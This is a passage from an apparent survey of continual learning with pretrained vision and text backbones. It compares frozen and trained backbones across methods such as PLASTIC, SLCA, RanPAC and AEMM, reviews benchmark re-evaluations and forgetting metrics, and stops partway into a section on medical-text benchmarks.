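When each task comes from a different dataset, the first task cannot represent the others. *Enhancing Plasticity for First Session Adaptation Continual Learning* (Marouf, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports that APER, which it calls ADAM, reached a final accuracy of 84.35% on VTAB, while class means with the backbone left frozen reached 84.44%. Tuning on the first of VTAB's five datasets therefore gained nothing.

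Their own method, PLASTIC, tunes adapters on the first task and then adapts the model a little more at test time, using the unlabelled test images. For each batch, it works in four steps:

1. It makes eight randomly altered copies of every image and averages the model's predictions over them.
2. It takes one gradient step that makes this average prediction more confident, changing only the normalisation layers, which hold about 40,000 weights.
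3. A penalty keeps the predictions close to those of a slowly updated "teacher" copy, which absorbs a little of each adaptation.
4. It resets the working copy before the next batch.

Marouf and colleagues compared PLASTIC with APER on 5-Datasets, whose collections differ greatly, and varied which collection came first. Both methods' scores changed with the order. PLASTIC scored higher in every order, and its largest lead was 10.29 points, when the sequence began with house numbers.

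Without the reset, PLASTIC's average accuracy over the VTAB sequence fell from 91.57% to 59.15%, and adapting all the weights instead of the normalisation layers brought it down to 43.26%. The method's drawbacks are that it processes only about eight images a second and that, unlike the rival methods, it learns from the test images.

A better head can make up for some of the missing plasticity. RanPAC also stops tuning after the first task, yet its final accuracy on VTAB in the same comparison was 90.32%, ahead of PLASTIC's 86.38%.

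### Training the whole backbone slowly

*SLCA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argued that the early comparisons had treated backbone training unfairly because they used one learning rate, 0.005, for the whole network. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 for the backbone and raising it to 0.01 for the head improved plain sequential training by 22 to 47 points on four datasets.

After each task, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe for all classes in the dataset. The probe's accuracy tended to rise as the backbone learned more tasks, and by the end it almost matched joint training of the whole network. Slow training therefore improved the features. The head trained along the way was much less accurate than the final probe, so it remained a problem.

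Their remedy, classifier alignment, retrains the head on artificial features, as HiDe-Prompt does. It draws 256 features per class from a Gaussian with the class's stored mean and covariance. The loss divides each vector of class scores by its length so that the head cannot lower the loss just by becoming more confident. The ablation measures how freezing affects final accuracy over ten tasks, with and without classifier alignment.

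| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate for the whole network | 41.77 | 26.95 | 40.02 | 27.57 |
| Frozen backbone | 63.75 | 34.64 | 60.44 | 24.51 |
| Slowly trained backbone | 88.86 | 71.80 | 68.07 | 49.74 |
| Frozen backbone, aligned head | 75.62 | 51.83 | 83.65 | 53.43 |
| Slowly trained backbone, aligned head (SLCA) | 91.53 | 77.00 | 84.71 | 67.73 |
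| Joint training | 93.22 | 79.60 | 88.00 | 80.31 |

With aligned heads, freezing cost 25 points on ImageNet-R, 16 on CIFAR-100, 14 on Stanford Cars and one on CUB-200.

Those figures overstate the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone, because the frozen system had a weak classifier head. It scored 75.62% on CIFAR-100, where class means on frozen features reach 81% to 84%. The best head that McDonnell and colleagues tested on a pretrained backbone without further training was a ridge classifier with random projection. SLCA beat it by only 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, 5 on ImageNet-R and 2 on Stanford Cars, and trailed it by 4 on CUB-200. These gaps are approximate because the two groups may have used different pretrained weights and settings.

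SLCA trailed joint training by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, 2.6 on ImageNet-R, 3.3 on CUB-200 and 12.6 on Stanford Cars. However, its joint-training score on ImageNet-R is modest, and the gap would be almost ten points if measured against McDonnell and colleagues' joint-training score of 86.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a backbone pretrained without labels. With this backbone, the aligned frozen system trailed SLCA by 12 points on ImageNet-R and by 3 points each on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, and tied with it on CUB-200.

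### Representation drift and how to correct it

SLCA's stored statistics become outdated because the backbone keeps changing. For example, if a feature is a single number, an old class has a stored mean of 2, and later training doubles every feature, the class's true mean becomes 4. SLCA still samples artificial features around 2, so the head learns the wrong boundary.

Rao, Xu and colleagues, in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Continual Learning with Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2026), estimate the drift and move the stored statistics accordingly. Their systems train one set of LoRA weights on all tasks, which makes the features drift. After each task, the method runs the current images through the model from before and after training, and fits a matrix A that turns the old features into the new ones. This is ridge regression again:

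A = F_new F_oldᵀ (F_old F_oldᵀ + γI)⁻¹

The columns of F_old and F_new are the feature vectors of the current images, scaled to length one, and γ is a small penalty. The method then updates every old class:

mean ← A × mean, covariance ← A × covariance × Aᵀ

In the example, A would be close to 2 and the stored mean would move from 2 to 4. The method assumes that old images drift in the same way as new ones, which cannot be tested without old images.

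A has 768 × 768 entries, so a small task has too few images to determine it. Rao and colleagues therefore mix A with the identity matrix, which leaves features unchanged. For n training images, they give the identity a weight of exp(−n / (α × 768)). Setting α to 1 worked best on the two fine-grained datasets. A task of 20 CUB-200 classes has about 600 training images, so the identity gets a weight of about 46%. The weight is almost zero for a CIFAR-100 task, which has 5,000 images.

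A second version adds a small neural network, with an initial weight of 0.1, to the linear map, because the linear map alone left errors and a full network overfitted. The experiments also include distillation, which penalises the backbone for changing its features on current images, and extra unlabelled images from unrelated datasets, which help to fit the map. With ImageNet-21K pretraining and ten tasks, the final accuracies were as follows.

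| | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 76.57 | 54.53 | 83.14 | 68.56 |
| With linear correction | 71.49 | 46.78 | 87.45 | 76.85 |
| With weakly nonlinear correction | 78.65 | 74.07 | 88.69 | 77.05 |
| Sequential training with distillation | 86.75 | 75.62 | 88.03 | 74.04 |
| Distillation, nonlinear correction, extra images | 87.15 | 80.50 | 91.48 | 80.00 |
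| RanPAC | 85.82 | 53.84 | 90.09 | 72.62 |
| Joint training | 88.43 | 83.79 | 93.56 | 82.74 |

The full method came within 1.3 to 3.3 points of joint training. With a backbone pretrained without labels, it beat joint training on CUB-200 by half a point.

The linear correction hurt performance on CUB-200 and Stanford Cars, the two datasets with the fewest images per task. On CUB-200, distillation produced nearly all of the improvement and correcting the drift afterwards added 0.4 points, so preventing drift worked better there than repairing it. On ImageNet-R, the correction added about 6 points on top of distillation.

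RanPAC, whose features stop changing after the first task, was only 1.3 points behind on CUB-200 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, but 7 behind on ImageNet-R. The 27-point gap on Stanford Cars is less certain, because RanPAC scored 74.6% on that dataset in the MIST experiments, 21 points higher than in this table.

### Seven datasets in sequence

Drift should do the most harm when successive tasks have little in common. In *Learning Adaptive and Expandable Mixture Model for Continual Learning* (2026), Ye, Zhong and colleagues trained systems on seven whole datasets in turn: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-R, photographs of crop diseases, CUB-200 and satellite images. They report both learning accuracy and forgetting, which few papers do. The table gives the values after the last dataset.

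| | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 73.10 | 3.62 | 76.21 |
| L2P | 47.87 | 38.49 | 80.86 |
| DualPrompt | 37.50 | 54.30 | 84.05 |
| SLCA | 27.44 | 65.32 | 83.43 |
| AEMM | 85.92 | 0.58 | 86.38 |

The three columns satisfy the identity for final accuracy almost exactly, which is some reassurance about the figures.

RanPAC forgot little but learned the least, about 8 points less per dataset than DualPrompt. L2P and DualPrompt also keep the backbone's weights frozen, yet they lost 38 and 54 points to forgetting, respectively. SLCA's slow learning rate gave good learning accuracy but no protection against forgetting, although SLCA had nearly matched joint training on CIFAR-100 alone. Either its stored statistics became badly outdated across such different datasets, or the settings did not suit it.

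AEMM, from Ye and colleagues, combines a frozen and a trainable backbone. They share all but the last few layers, and only the trainable backbone's copy of those last layers is updated. A small module weighs the two sets of features for each image, and each dataset gets its own small classifier. During training, one penalty keeps the old classifiers' predictions steady and another keeps the trainable layers' features steady. AEMM learned about 10 points more per dataset than RanPAC and forgot less. The setting is task-incremental, so AEMM is told which dataset each image comes from and avoids the hard problem of telling the datasets apart.

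### Starting weights, training depth and the ranking of methods

A comparison of frozen and trained backbones also depends on which methods researchers run on them, and the ranking of those methods can change with the experimental setup.

Starting weights can change which method scores higher. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (Lee, Zhong and Wang, 2022) compared two methods that store old images, on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks with one pass over the data. From random weights, SCR scored 25.80% and iCaRL 14.26%. When both started from a small network pretrained on ImageNet, iCaRL scored 56.64% and SCR 51.93%. The paper found that methods that restrict weight changes less tended to gain more from pretraining. Forgetting also depended on the type of fine-tuning. A pretrained network forgot 17.99% when it trained on the new images without using their labels, and 91.12%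 when it trained with labels.

The number of trainable layers has a similar effect. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) trained only the last one, two, three or six of the eight blocks of layers in ResNet-18, an image network, or all eight. At each depth they ran five standard methods: online EWC and SI, which penalise changes to important weights; LwF, which uses distillation; GEM, which keeps updates from conflicting with stored examples; and DER. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and each of four sets of small greyscale images into five, and used 11 task orders per dataset.

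They reason that freezing a block during training removes its part of the gradient, and with it some of the signal for learning the new task and some of the signal from the term that protects old tasks. Freezing may therefore harm some methods of protecting old tasks more than others.

Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings of the five methods at different depths agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Its average ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST (clothing images) to 0.79 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). This means that about one in four pairs of methods swapped places when the depth changed on Fashion MNIST, and about one in ten on KMNIST. The rankings agreed least between the shallowest and the deepest training.

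Iordache and colleagues then looked at why deeper training behaves differently, mainly with LwF on Fashion MNIST. As more blocks were trained, the gradients grew larger, the network forgot more, and gradient size and forgetting became more closely linked. The other methods generally followed the same trend, with some exceptions such as DER, which forgot more with three trainable blocks than with six.

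This supports the view that freezing layers improves stability, but only under easy conditions. The images were small and the tests were task-incremental. The network also started from random weights, so the frozen blocks held random features rather than useful pretrained ones. Every depth used the same learning rate and method settings, so some of the changes in ranking may come from settings that suited one depth better than another. Similarly, using a single learning rate had made sequential fine-tuning look ineffective before SLCA.

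## Re-evaluations of the benchmarks

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from the people who designed the methods. They also chose the settings, the pretrained weights and the forgetting measure, and any of these choices can make a frozen-backbone method look more stable than it is. Several groups have since rerun the methods under different conditions.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

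Every method has settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the width of an adapter. Researchers usually run the whole task sequence with many combinations of settings and report the accuracy of the best one on the same sequence. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) object that this is impossible in practice because it requires the data of all future tasks. They add that many papers, including the APER and EASE papers, pick their settings directly on the test images.

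Their protocol separates tuning from testing:

1. Draw 30 random combinations of settings for a method.
2. Run each combination on a tuning dataset with five class orders.
3. Keep the combination with the best harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy.
4. Run it unchanged on different data, with the same number of tasks and of classes per task, again with five class orders.

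The study took more than 8,000 training runs. In those that started from random weights, a 2021 method beat most of the newer methods tested. For the pretrained ViT-B/16, Cha and Cho compared six methods on CUB-200, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, either whole or cut into halves of 100 classes, which gave 20 tests. The table shows the final accuracy in four of them, with the dataset used for tuning listed first.

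| | CUB-200 → ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R → CUB-200, 10 tasks | Half of ImageNet-R → other half, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R → ImageNet-A, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.86 | 69.75 | 70.35 | 36.97 |
| DualPrompt | 66.33 | 71.74 | 69.97 | 47.54 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.86 | 72.30 | 72.17 | 50.07 |
| APER | 72.68 | 85.90 | 72.84 | 53.86 |
| EASE | 61.96 | 74.00 | 78.33 | 53.99 |
| RanPAC | 79.59 | 89.99 | 80.70 | 38.53 |

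EASE scored lower than the older APER in 15 of the 20 tests, and the selected settings may explain why. The search on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, selected a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 64 images and adapters with a bottleneck of 8. A public code library lists 0.05, 16 and 64 for EASE, which means much stronger training. With the settings selected on CUB-200, EASE reached 61.96% on ImageNet-R and 49.32% on ImageNet-A, close to the 61.35% and 49.24% that Lu and colleagues measured for SimpleCIL, which does no training. The standard deviation of EASE over five class orders on ImageNet-R was only 0.06 points, which also resembles a system that does no training. The adapters had apparently learned almost nothing, which does no harm on CUB-200 because the pretrained features already fit that dataset.

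With settings chosen on ImageNet-R, EASE scored 74.00% on CUB-200. Class means alone reach 85% to 87% on that dataset, so the training was probably too strong. When the tuning and test data were two halves of ImageNet-R, EASE beat APER by 5.5 points. The published advantage of EASE is therefore real, but it depends on knowing roughly how far the new images are from the pretraining data. Tuning such a method sets a balance between stability and plasticity, and the best balance can differ between datasets.

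CODA-Prompt was the best of the three prompt methods in 14 of the 20 tests, but in six of those its lead was less than one point.

RanPAC had the highest final accuracy in 15 of the 20 tests. In the other five, its standard deviation over the five class orders was between 16 and 32 points. One of these tests split half of CUB-200 into 20 tasks. RanPAC's final accuracy there was 73.73% with a standard deviation of 31.52, while its average accuracy over the sequence was 89.58%. Four runs that ended at about 89% and one that ended at about 11% would produce this mean and spread. The high average over the sequence suggests that the low run was accurate until near the end.

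This does not look like ordinary forgetting, because the ridge classifier recalculates its weights from stored sums after every task. A bad solution leaves those sums intact, so the classifier can recover at the next step. A likely cause is the penalty λ, which RanPAC chooses using a held-out fifth of the current task's images. A task of five bird species has about 150 training images, so only about 30 are used to choose λ. Thede and colleagues also found RanPAC too variable to report on two datasets, including CUB-200.

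The grid of settings for EASE has more than a million combinations, so the study's 30 random draws may miss good ones. One comparison of original and tuned settings also seems to be mislabeled. It lists 71.21% for APER and 78.27% for RanPAC on CUB-200, but the same methods scored about 86% and 90% on that dataset in the later tests. The figures look like ImageNet-R scores. Cha and Cho also assume that the user knows the number of tasks and their size in advance. They report only accuracy, so their results cannot show whether the methods lost accuracy by forgetting or by learning less.

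### Classes that the backbone has already seen

Many benchmark classes also appear in the pretraining data. Both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain lions and oranges, for example, and ImageNet-R consists entirely of ImageNet classes in other visual styles. A backbone that learned to recognise lions during pretraining has little left to learn when lions appear as a "new" class. Freezing it therefore appears not to reduce plasticity, and the high final accuracy partly measures what it learned in pretraining.

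In 2022, Gyuhak Kim, Bing Liu and Zixuan Ke pretrained a backbone without this overlap. They manually removed 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, and trained on the remaining 611. Kang, Wang and colleagues reran several methods on this backbone in *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), which introduced MISA. MISA had a second source of overlap because it trains its prompts on ImageNet-1K before the first task, so Kang and colleagues obtained the unpublished list of removed classes and repeated that step without those classes.

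The table gives final accuracy on the standard backbone, then on the one pretrained without the overlapping classes. The figures come from streams with blurred task boundaries and a single pass over the data, so they are lower than the usual ten-task scores. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) trains the whole network, and MVP is an earlier prompt method for such streams.

| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
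|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 52.8 → 29.4 | 31.0 → 23.3 | 20.7 → 19.9 |
| DualPrompt | 56.8 → 42.7 | 48.7 → 31.2 | 29.2 → 26.7 |
| MVP | 62.6 → 35.5 | 52.8 → 26.8 | 32.0 → 24.2 |
| MISA | 81.0 → 53.8 | 74.8 → 47.4 | 43.9 → 35.9 |

MISA lost 27 points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two datasets whose classes Kim et al. had removed, and 8 points on ImageNet-R. It still led on all three, but its lead over the next best method on CIFAR-100 shrank from 18 points to 11. MVP, which had beaten DualPrompt on every dataset, now did worse than DualPrompt on all of them.

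Overlap cannot explain all of the drop. A backbone pretrained on 611 classes has also seen fewer and less varied images, so it would probably do worse on any new data. The smaller drop on ImageNet-R gives only a rough idea of this general weakness, because nobody deliberately removed its classes and some are probably still among the 611. A better test would compare two networks pretrained on equally many classes and images, only one of which had seen the benchmark's classes.

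Kang and colleagues do not report forgetting on the new backbone, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from weaker learning and how much from greater forgetting. Weaker learning seems more likely to account for most of it, since the features are worse from the start. Overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmarks could be even greater in most other papers, which use backbones pretrained on the 21,000 categories of ImageNet-21K.

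### Choosing prompts for a whole batch

Some prompt methods choose prompts for a whole batch of test images instead of for each image. The best known, DAP, generates prompts with a small network and adjusts them according to a predicted task. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues question whether its surprisingly high scores are comparable with those of other methods, and Cha and Cho left it out of their tests for the same reason.

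As with the batch votes in the experiments by Le and colleagues, pooling helps only if all the images in a batch come from one task. In a shuffled test set, a batch of eight images drawn from ten tasks rarely has more than three from any one task, so giving all eight the same prompt would be wrong for most of them. Testing one image at a time removes the advantage of pooling.

### One code base, different backbones and training lengths

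Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) first checked that *LibContinual*, a common implementation of 19 methods, reproduced published results when each method used its original backbone, learning rate and training schedule. For L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt, RanPAC and InfLoRA on ten-task CIFAR-100, the new scores were within one point of the published scores the paper lists. This is good evidence that those scores don't depend on one laboratory's code. Reported scores for the same method can still vary, though. *LibContinual* lists a published score of 83.05% for DualPrompt, while the DualPrompt paper reported 86.51%.

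Reproducing each method with its own settings does not make the methods comparable, so Li and colleagues also ran them on streams that allow only one pass over the data, in batches of ten images. A third experiment used the five image datasets in 5-datasets. In one version each dataset was a task, and in the other all the classes were pooled and shuffled into tasks. The table gives final accuracies, but only the second and third columns are certain to come from one-pass training.

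| | CIFAR-100, original schedule | CIFAR-100, one pass | ImageNet-R, one pass | Five datasets, one per task | Five datasets, classes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 82.85 | 79.07 | 62.78 | 64.69 | 47.59 |
| DualPrompt | 83.22 | 76.22 | 62.76 | 73.53 | 52.81 |
| CODA-Prompt | 85.33 | 81.73 | 68.87 | 71.54 | 55.35 |
| InfLoRA | 86.54 | 82.96 | 67.36 | 83.67 | 57.13 |
| RanPAC | 91.83 | 88.14 | 69.70 | 87.10 | 58.02 |
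| MoE-Adapter4CL | 78.91 | 79.42 | 86.59 | 52.94 | 76.78 |

With their original training schedules, L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt and InfLoRA scored within four points of each other on CIFAR-100. Changing the training length can shift scores by as much. With one pass over the data, DualPrompt scored seven points lower and the others about four points lower, although the two experiments may differ in other ways too.

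The last row shows the effect of the backbone. MoE-Adapter4CL adds small expert modules to CLIP, while the other five methods use a ViT-B/16 image classifier. MoE-Adapter4CL scored nine points below RanPAC on CIFAR-100 with one pass and 17 points above it on ImageNet-R. Most of this reversal is likely due to the pretrained model, because CLIP learned from captioned images, can use the names of the classes, and has probably seen many cartoons and drawings. Comparisons with methods that start from random weights are even less informative about freezing. The replay method iCaRL scored 16.16% on one-pass CIFAR-100 without pretraining, and Li and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the pretrained features.

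The results on shuffled classes are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks usually group related classes into tasks, which gives methods a shortcut. Shuffling the classes lowered RanPAC's score by 29 points, and they suggest that its single random projection cannot separate very different classes within one task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the projection is the same in both versions of the experiment, and with fixed features and a fixed penalty the ridge classifier reaches the same final weights however the classes are grouped. The drop must come from parts that do depend on the grouping, such as the tuning on the first task and the choice of λ, or from a difference in how the two versions train and score the model. A shuffled first task should prepare the features better for later tasks, since it contains images from several datasets. The drop shows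 that this implementation is sensitive to grouping, but not why. The criticism about grouping also applies less to Split CIFAR-100, because researchers normally assign its classes to tasks at random.

The compared methods also use unequal amounts of memory. *LibContinual* counts everything a method stores beyond the backbone. On Tiny ImageNet, RanPAC scored 88.33% with 16 MB of extra storage and 89.55% with 439 MB, so the additional 423 MB raised accuracy by about one point. The matrix G probably explains both sizes, since 2,000 random projections need 4 million entries, or 16 MB at four bytes each, and 10,000 need 400 MB. The same comparison lists more than 440 MB for L2P, but L2P's pool for CIFAR-100 holds only 46,080 numbers, less than 0.2 MB, so the count must include something other than prompts and keys.

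### What a forgetting score leaves out

The two broadest re-evaluations, by Cha and Cho and by Li and colleagues, test how accurate these methods are but report neither forgetting nor learning accuracy, so they don't show how stable the methods are. Papers that do report forgetting don't all calculate it the same way. Kang and colleagues average over all tasks, including the last one, which the model has had no time to forget. With five tasks, this makes forgetting a fifth lower than under the usual definition, which would raise MISA's forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 10.35 points to about 12.9. Even under the usual definition, low forgetting can reflect low learning accuracy, as it did for OVOR-Deep on 100 tasks.

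Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* that near-zero accuracy on an old task may overstate forgetting, because a network might relearn the task quickly, as people often do with things they seem to have forgotten. They therefore saved the network after each task and tested it on all the tasks, past and future, after training it on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples. They tested six methods on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks built from handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, mostly with ResNet-18.

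Without extra examples, plain sequential training often scored close to chance on old tasks. With five extra examples, it nearly matched methods that had replayed old images throughout training. Tasks the network had never learned improved much less from the same number of examples, so the recovery relied on something the network had retained. This agrees with the probing studies, in which features often survived when the output layer failed.

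The test also showed differences in plasticity among the six methods, which all had about the same accuracy right after learning a task. When given ten examples of future tasks, EWC did clearly worse than the others on the long sequences, and it became worse as training went on. The penalty that protected its old weights had apparently made it harder to learn from a few new examples.

Inamdar and colleagues measure the speed of adaptation by plotting the loss against the number of examples, rescaling the loss so that its highest value is 1 and its lowest is 0, and dividing the area under the curve by the number of examples. (This follows their description in words; the printed formula differs slightly.) A lower score means faster learning. For example, suppose that two models both start at a loss of 0.8 and reach 0.2 after ten examples. If one model's loss falls evenly, it scores 0.5, while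 if the other's drops to 0.3 after one example and then falls evenly, it scores 0.13. By this measure, the replay methods adapted more slowly than plain sequential training, although their accuracy after a few examples was high.

Because the rescaling removes the starting and final levels, a model that improves from 94% to 95% can get the same score as one that improves from 20% to 90%. This is a serious drawback for judging pretrained features that are good from the start.

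Inamdar and colleagues did not test frozen-backbone methods. A classifier that uses class means on fixed features forgets nothing once the task is known, and a few examples from one old task can indicate which task it is. The classifier would then look perfectly stable in a few-shot recovery test, while a user who doesn't know the task would still get the wrong labels. Evaluations need both few-shot recovery, which measures whether knowledge survives somewhere in the system, and final accuracy, which measures whether the system can use it unaided.

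### What a paper should report

Before readers can believe that a frozen-backbone method "prevents forgetting", the paper should give them:

1. **The accuracy matrix.** Failing that, final accuracy, learning accuracy and forgetting, with the exact formulas, so that readers can check the figures against each other.
2. **A list of what changes after the first task.** It should cover the head, prompts, keys, adapters and stored statistics, and state whether an old image still produces the same features.
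3. **Class means and a ridge classifier on the same pretrained weights.** The forgetting of the class means shows how much accuracy old classes lose merely because new ones arrive.
4. **A well-tuned joint model and a trained-backbone baseline.** Without them, nobody can tell how much plasticity the frozen weights cost.
5. **The source of the settings.** The paper should name the data used for tuning, the number of combinations tried, and the effort spent on rival methods, and should include a test on a dataset that played no part in tuning.
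6. **The exact backbone and its overlap with the benchmark.** At least one test should use classes that the backbone did not see in pretraining.
7. **Accuracy with one test image at a time.** A method that needs batches from a single task should compete with methods that receive the task's identity.
8. **Results for every class order.** A mean can hide one failed run in five. The number of passes, the task sizes and the extra memory belong beside these results.
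9. **A long sequence of small tasks.** The learning accuracy there shows whether the method still learns when each task offers little data.
10. **Recovery on old tasks after a few examples.** This helps to tell lost knowledge from knowledge that the classifier no longer uses, provided that the paper reports it beside the unaided accuracy.

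## Applied tests with sensors, medical text and robots

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from sorting photographs into a growing list of classes. Old classes lose accuracy partly because the new ones become possible answers, and freezing cannot prevent that. Some practical problems add no new classes. When a fitness watch gets a new wearer, for example, it still has to recognize the same activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Any loss of accuracy on earlier wearers must then come from changes inside the system, so these problems are a cleaner test of what freezing protects.

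### Recognising activities from wearable sensors

In *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four public datasets of motion-sensor recordings. Each task is one person, and the activities stay the same across tasks. PAMAP2, the dataset they discuss most, has eight people doing twelve activities. They pretrained the backbone, a convolutional network with about 7.4 million weights, on phone recordings of 51 other people. All tasks share one linear classifier, and the system stores no old data.

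They also added small trainable "gates" after each of the network's four stacks of layers. A stack outputs several hundred channels, each of which tracks one pattern in the signal over time. A gate averages each channel over time, giving a list of numbers z, and turns that list into one multiplier per channel:

g = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z))

new channel c = g_c × old channel c

W₁ and W₂ are small trainable matrices, and the sigmoid function keeps every multiplier between 0 and 1. A gate can therefore weaken a channel that a person's movements make too strong, but it cannot create a new channel.

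The table gives averages over ten random orders of people, in per cent or percentage points.

| | PAMAP2: final | Forgetting | Learning accuracy | DSA: final | UCI-HAR: final | RealWorld: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone trains | 56.7 | 39.7 | 96.5 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 51.4 |
| Backbone trains, with gates | 64.9 | 31.3 | 96.2 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 56.3 |
| Backbone frozen | 76.5 | 17.5 | 93.9 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
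| Backbone frozen, with gates | 77.7 | 16.2 | 93.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 65.6 |
| Upper bound | 92.8 | 0 | 92.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 79.9 |

Without gates, freezing more than halved forgetting on PAMAP2 and raised final accuracy by 20 points, but it lowered learning accuracy by 2.6 points. With gates in both systems, freezing cut forgetting from 31.3 to 16.2 points and raised final accuracy from 64.9% to 77.7%. Freezing also helped on the other three datasets, by 4 to 13 points.

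Gates contributed much less. On the frozen backbone they added 1.2 points on PAMAP2, less than the standard deviation across orders, and at most 3 points elsewhere. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues write that the gates restore the adaptation lost through freezing, but learning accuracy on PAMAP2 was the same with and without them. On UCI-HAR, freezing lowered learning accuracy by 4.9 points and the gates recovered 0.9.

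The third row matters most for forgetting because the system's features never change and no activities are added. The whole loss therefore comes from training the linear classifier on one person after another. The loss is 17.5 points, or 20 by the usual definition, which leaves out the last task. A ridge classifier would end with the same weights regardless of the order of people, but the study does not include one.

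Rahimi Azghan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far gates can move the features. If U is the output of a frozen stack, and H and H′ are its gated versions before and after a new task, then

‖H′ − H‖ ≤ δ × ‖U‖

where δ is the largest change in any multiplier. If no multiplier moves by more than 0.2, the features move by at most a fifth of the size of U. But the proof guarantees only that δ is below 1, so by itself it allows a change almost as large as the features themselves. It also assumes that U stays the same. That holds for the first stack, but each later stack takes the gated output of the one before as its input, so its own output changes as well.

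The experiments give better support for limiting what can train. With ordinary trainable layers instead of gates between the frozen backbone and the classifier, learning accuracy on PAMAP2 rose from 93.9% with no extra layer to 95.3% with three, but forgetting rose from 17.5 to 25.3 points and final accuracy fell to 70.1%.

Once methods could store old data, freezing the backbone went from an advantage to a disadvantage. DER++, a replay method, stores 500 old recordings with the network's earlier outputs for them, and trains the whole network. It reached 90.1% on PAMAP2 with 6.3 points of forgetting. The frozen backbone with gates and a memory of the same size reached 84.3% with 6.1 points. Forgetting was nearly equal, so the gap of almost six points comes from the frozen network learning new tasks less well. Across the four datasets, DER++ led by 5 to 8 points.

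The remaining reasons to freeze the backbone are practical. Each training step takes 40% less time, peak memory use falls by about a quarter, and the device does not have to keep 10 MB of raw movement data, which can reveal a wearer's health and habits.

The recordings are cut into windows that overlap by half, and the training and test windows come from the same person. Some test windows may therefore share readings with training windows, which could make learning accuracy look too high. The paper also gives a single learning rate, which may have affected the results, since SLCA showed that a slower rate for the backbone can help sequential training considerably.

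### MARS: the same result with or without a frozen encoder

In *MARS*, Yan (2026) ran each of six methods twice, once with a trainable pretrained encoder and once with a frozen one. The encoder was CLIP for images and BERT for text.

Yan's own method places a memory of "slots" between the encoder and the classifier. Each slot i holds a key, a scaling vector γᵢ and a shift vector βᵢ. A router compares the encoder's features with the keys and gives each slot a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. The features then become

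adapted features = (Σ pᵢγᵢ) ⊙ (normalised features) + Σ pᵢβᵢ

The memory starts with 32 slots and adds one when a statistical test indicates that too many inputs match no slot well. Training on each task first adjusts the slots, with a penalty for moving far from the frozen features, and then adjusts only the classifier. To protect old knowledge, the second stage keeps the classifier's outputs close to those of its earlier version on new inputs and on "anchors". An anchor is a running average of the features sent to one slot, so the system stores no old examples.

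The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and on 19 sets of product reviews. All the review sets use the same three labels (positive, neutral and negative), so no new classes appear there either.

| | CIFAR-100: encoder trains | Encoder frozen | Reviews: encoder trains | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.74 | 30.26 | 60.90 | 61.30 |
| EWC | 47.84 | 47.60 | 70.26 | 70.66 |
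| DER++ | 52.24 | 51.72 | 75.53 | 75.91 |
| MARS | 57.33 | 57.50 | 79.45 | 79.85 |

Freezing the encoder made almost no difference to any method. Plain fine-tuning had an equally low final score with a frozen encoder, where only small added parts could change. On the reviews, it finished 18.5 points behind MARS. New classes cannot explain that gap, so the small trained parts must account for it, either because later reviews overwrote them or because they learned each set poorly. The two causes are hard to separate because Yan reports neither forgetting nor learning accuracy, though the gains from methods designed to protect old knowledge suggest overwriting. These results do not support Yan's claim that a fixed backbone amplifies forgetting.

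Protecting the small parts helped. MARS ended at 49.46% on Tiny ImageNet, and removing slot growth, the anchors or either training stage lowered this to between 40% and 43%.

There are reasons to be cautious about all these figures. MARS scored 57.5% on CIFAR-100, while MoE-Adapter4CL, which also uses CLIP, scored 78.91% in the *LibContinual* experiments. The study also did not test a class-mean or ridge classifier, so it is unclear whether MARS beats a system that trains nothing. Training a whole encoder changed every score by less than one point, which is odd because other groups found large effects in both directions. The training settings may have left the encoder nearly unchanged, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about freezing itself.

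### Medical text: separate adapters or shared updates

If forgetting happens in the small trained parts, giving each task its own part should help. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedCL-Bench* on ten biomedical text datasets. The tasks include answering research questions, checking health claims, finding drug interactions and labelling papers by topic. The main model is T5-base, a language model with about 220 million weights. It learns the datasets one after another, in eight different orders, with at most 1,000 training examples per dataset.

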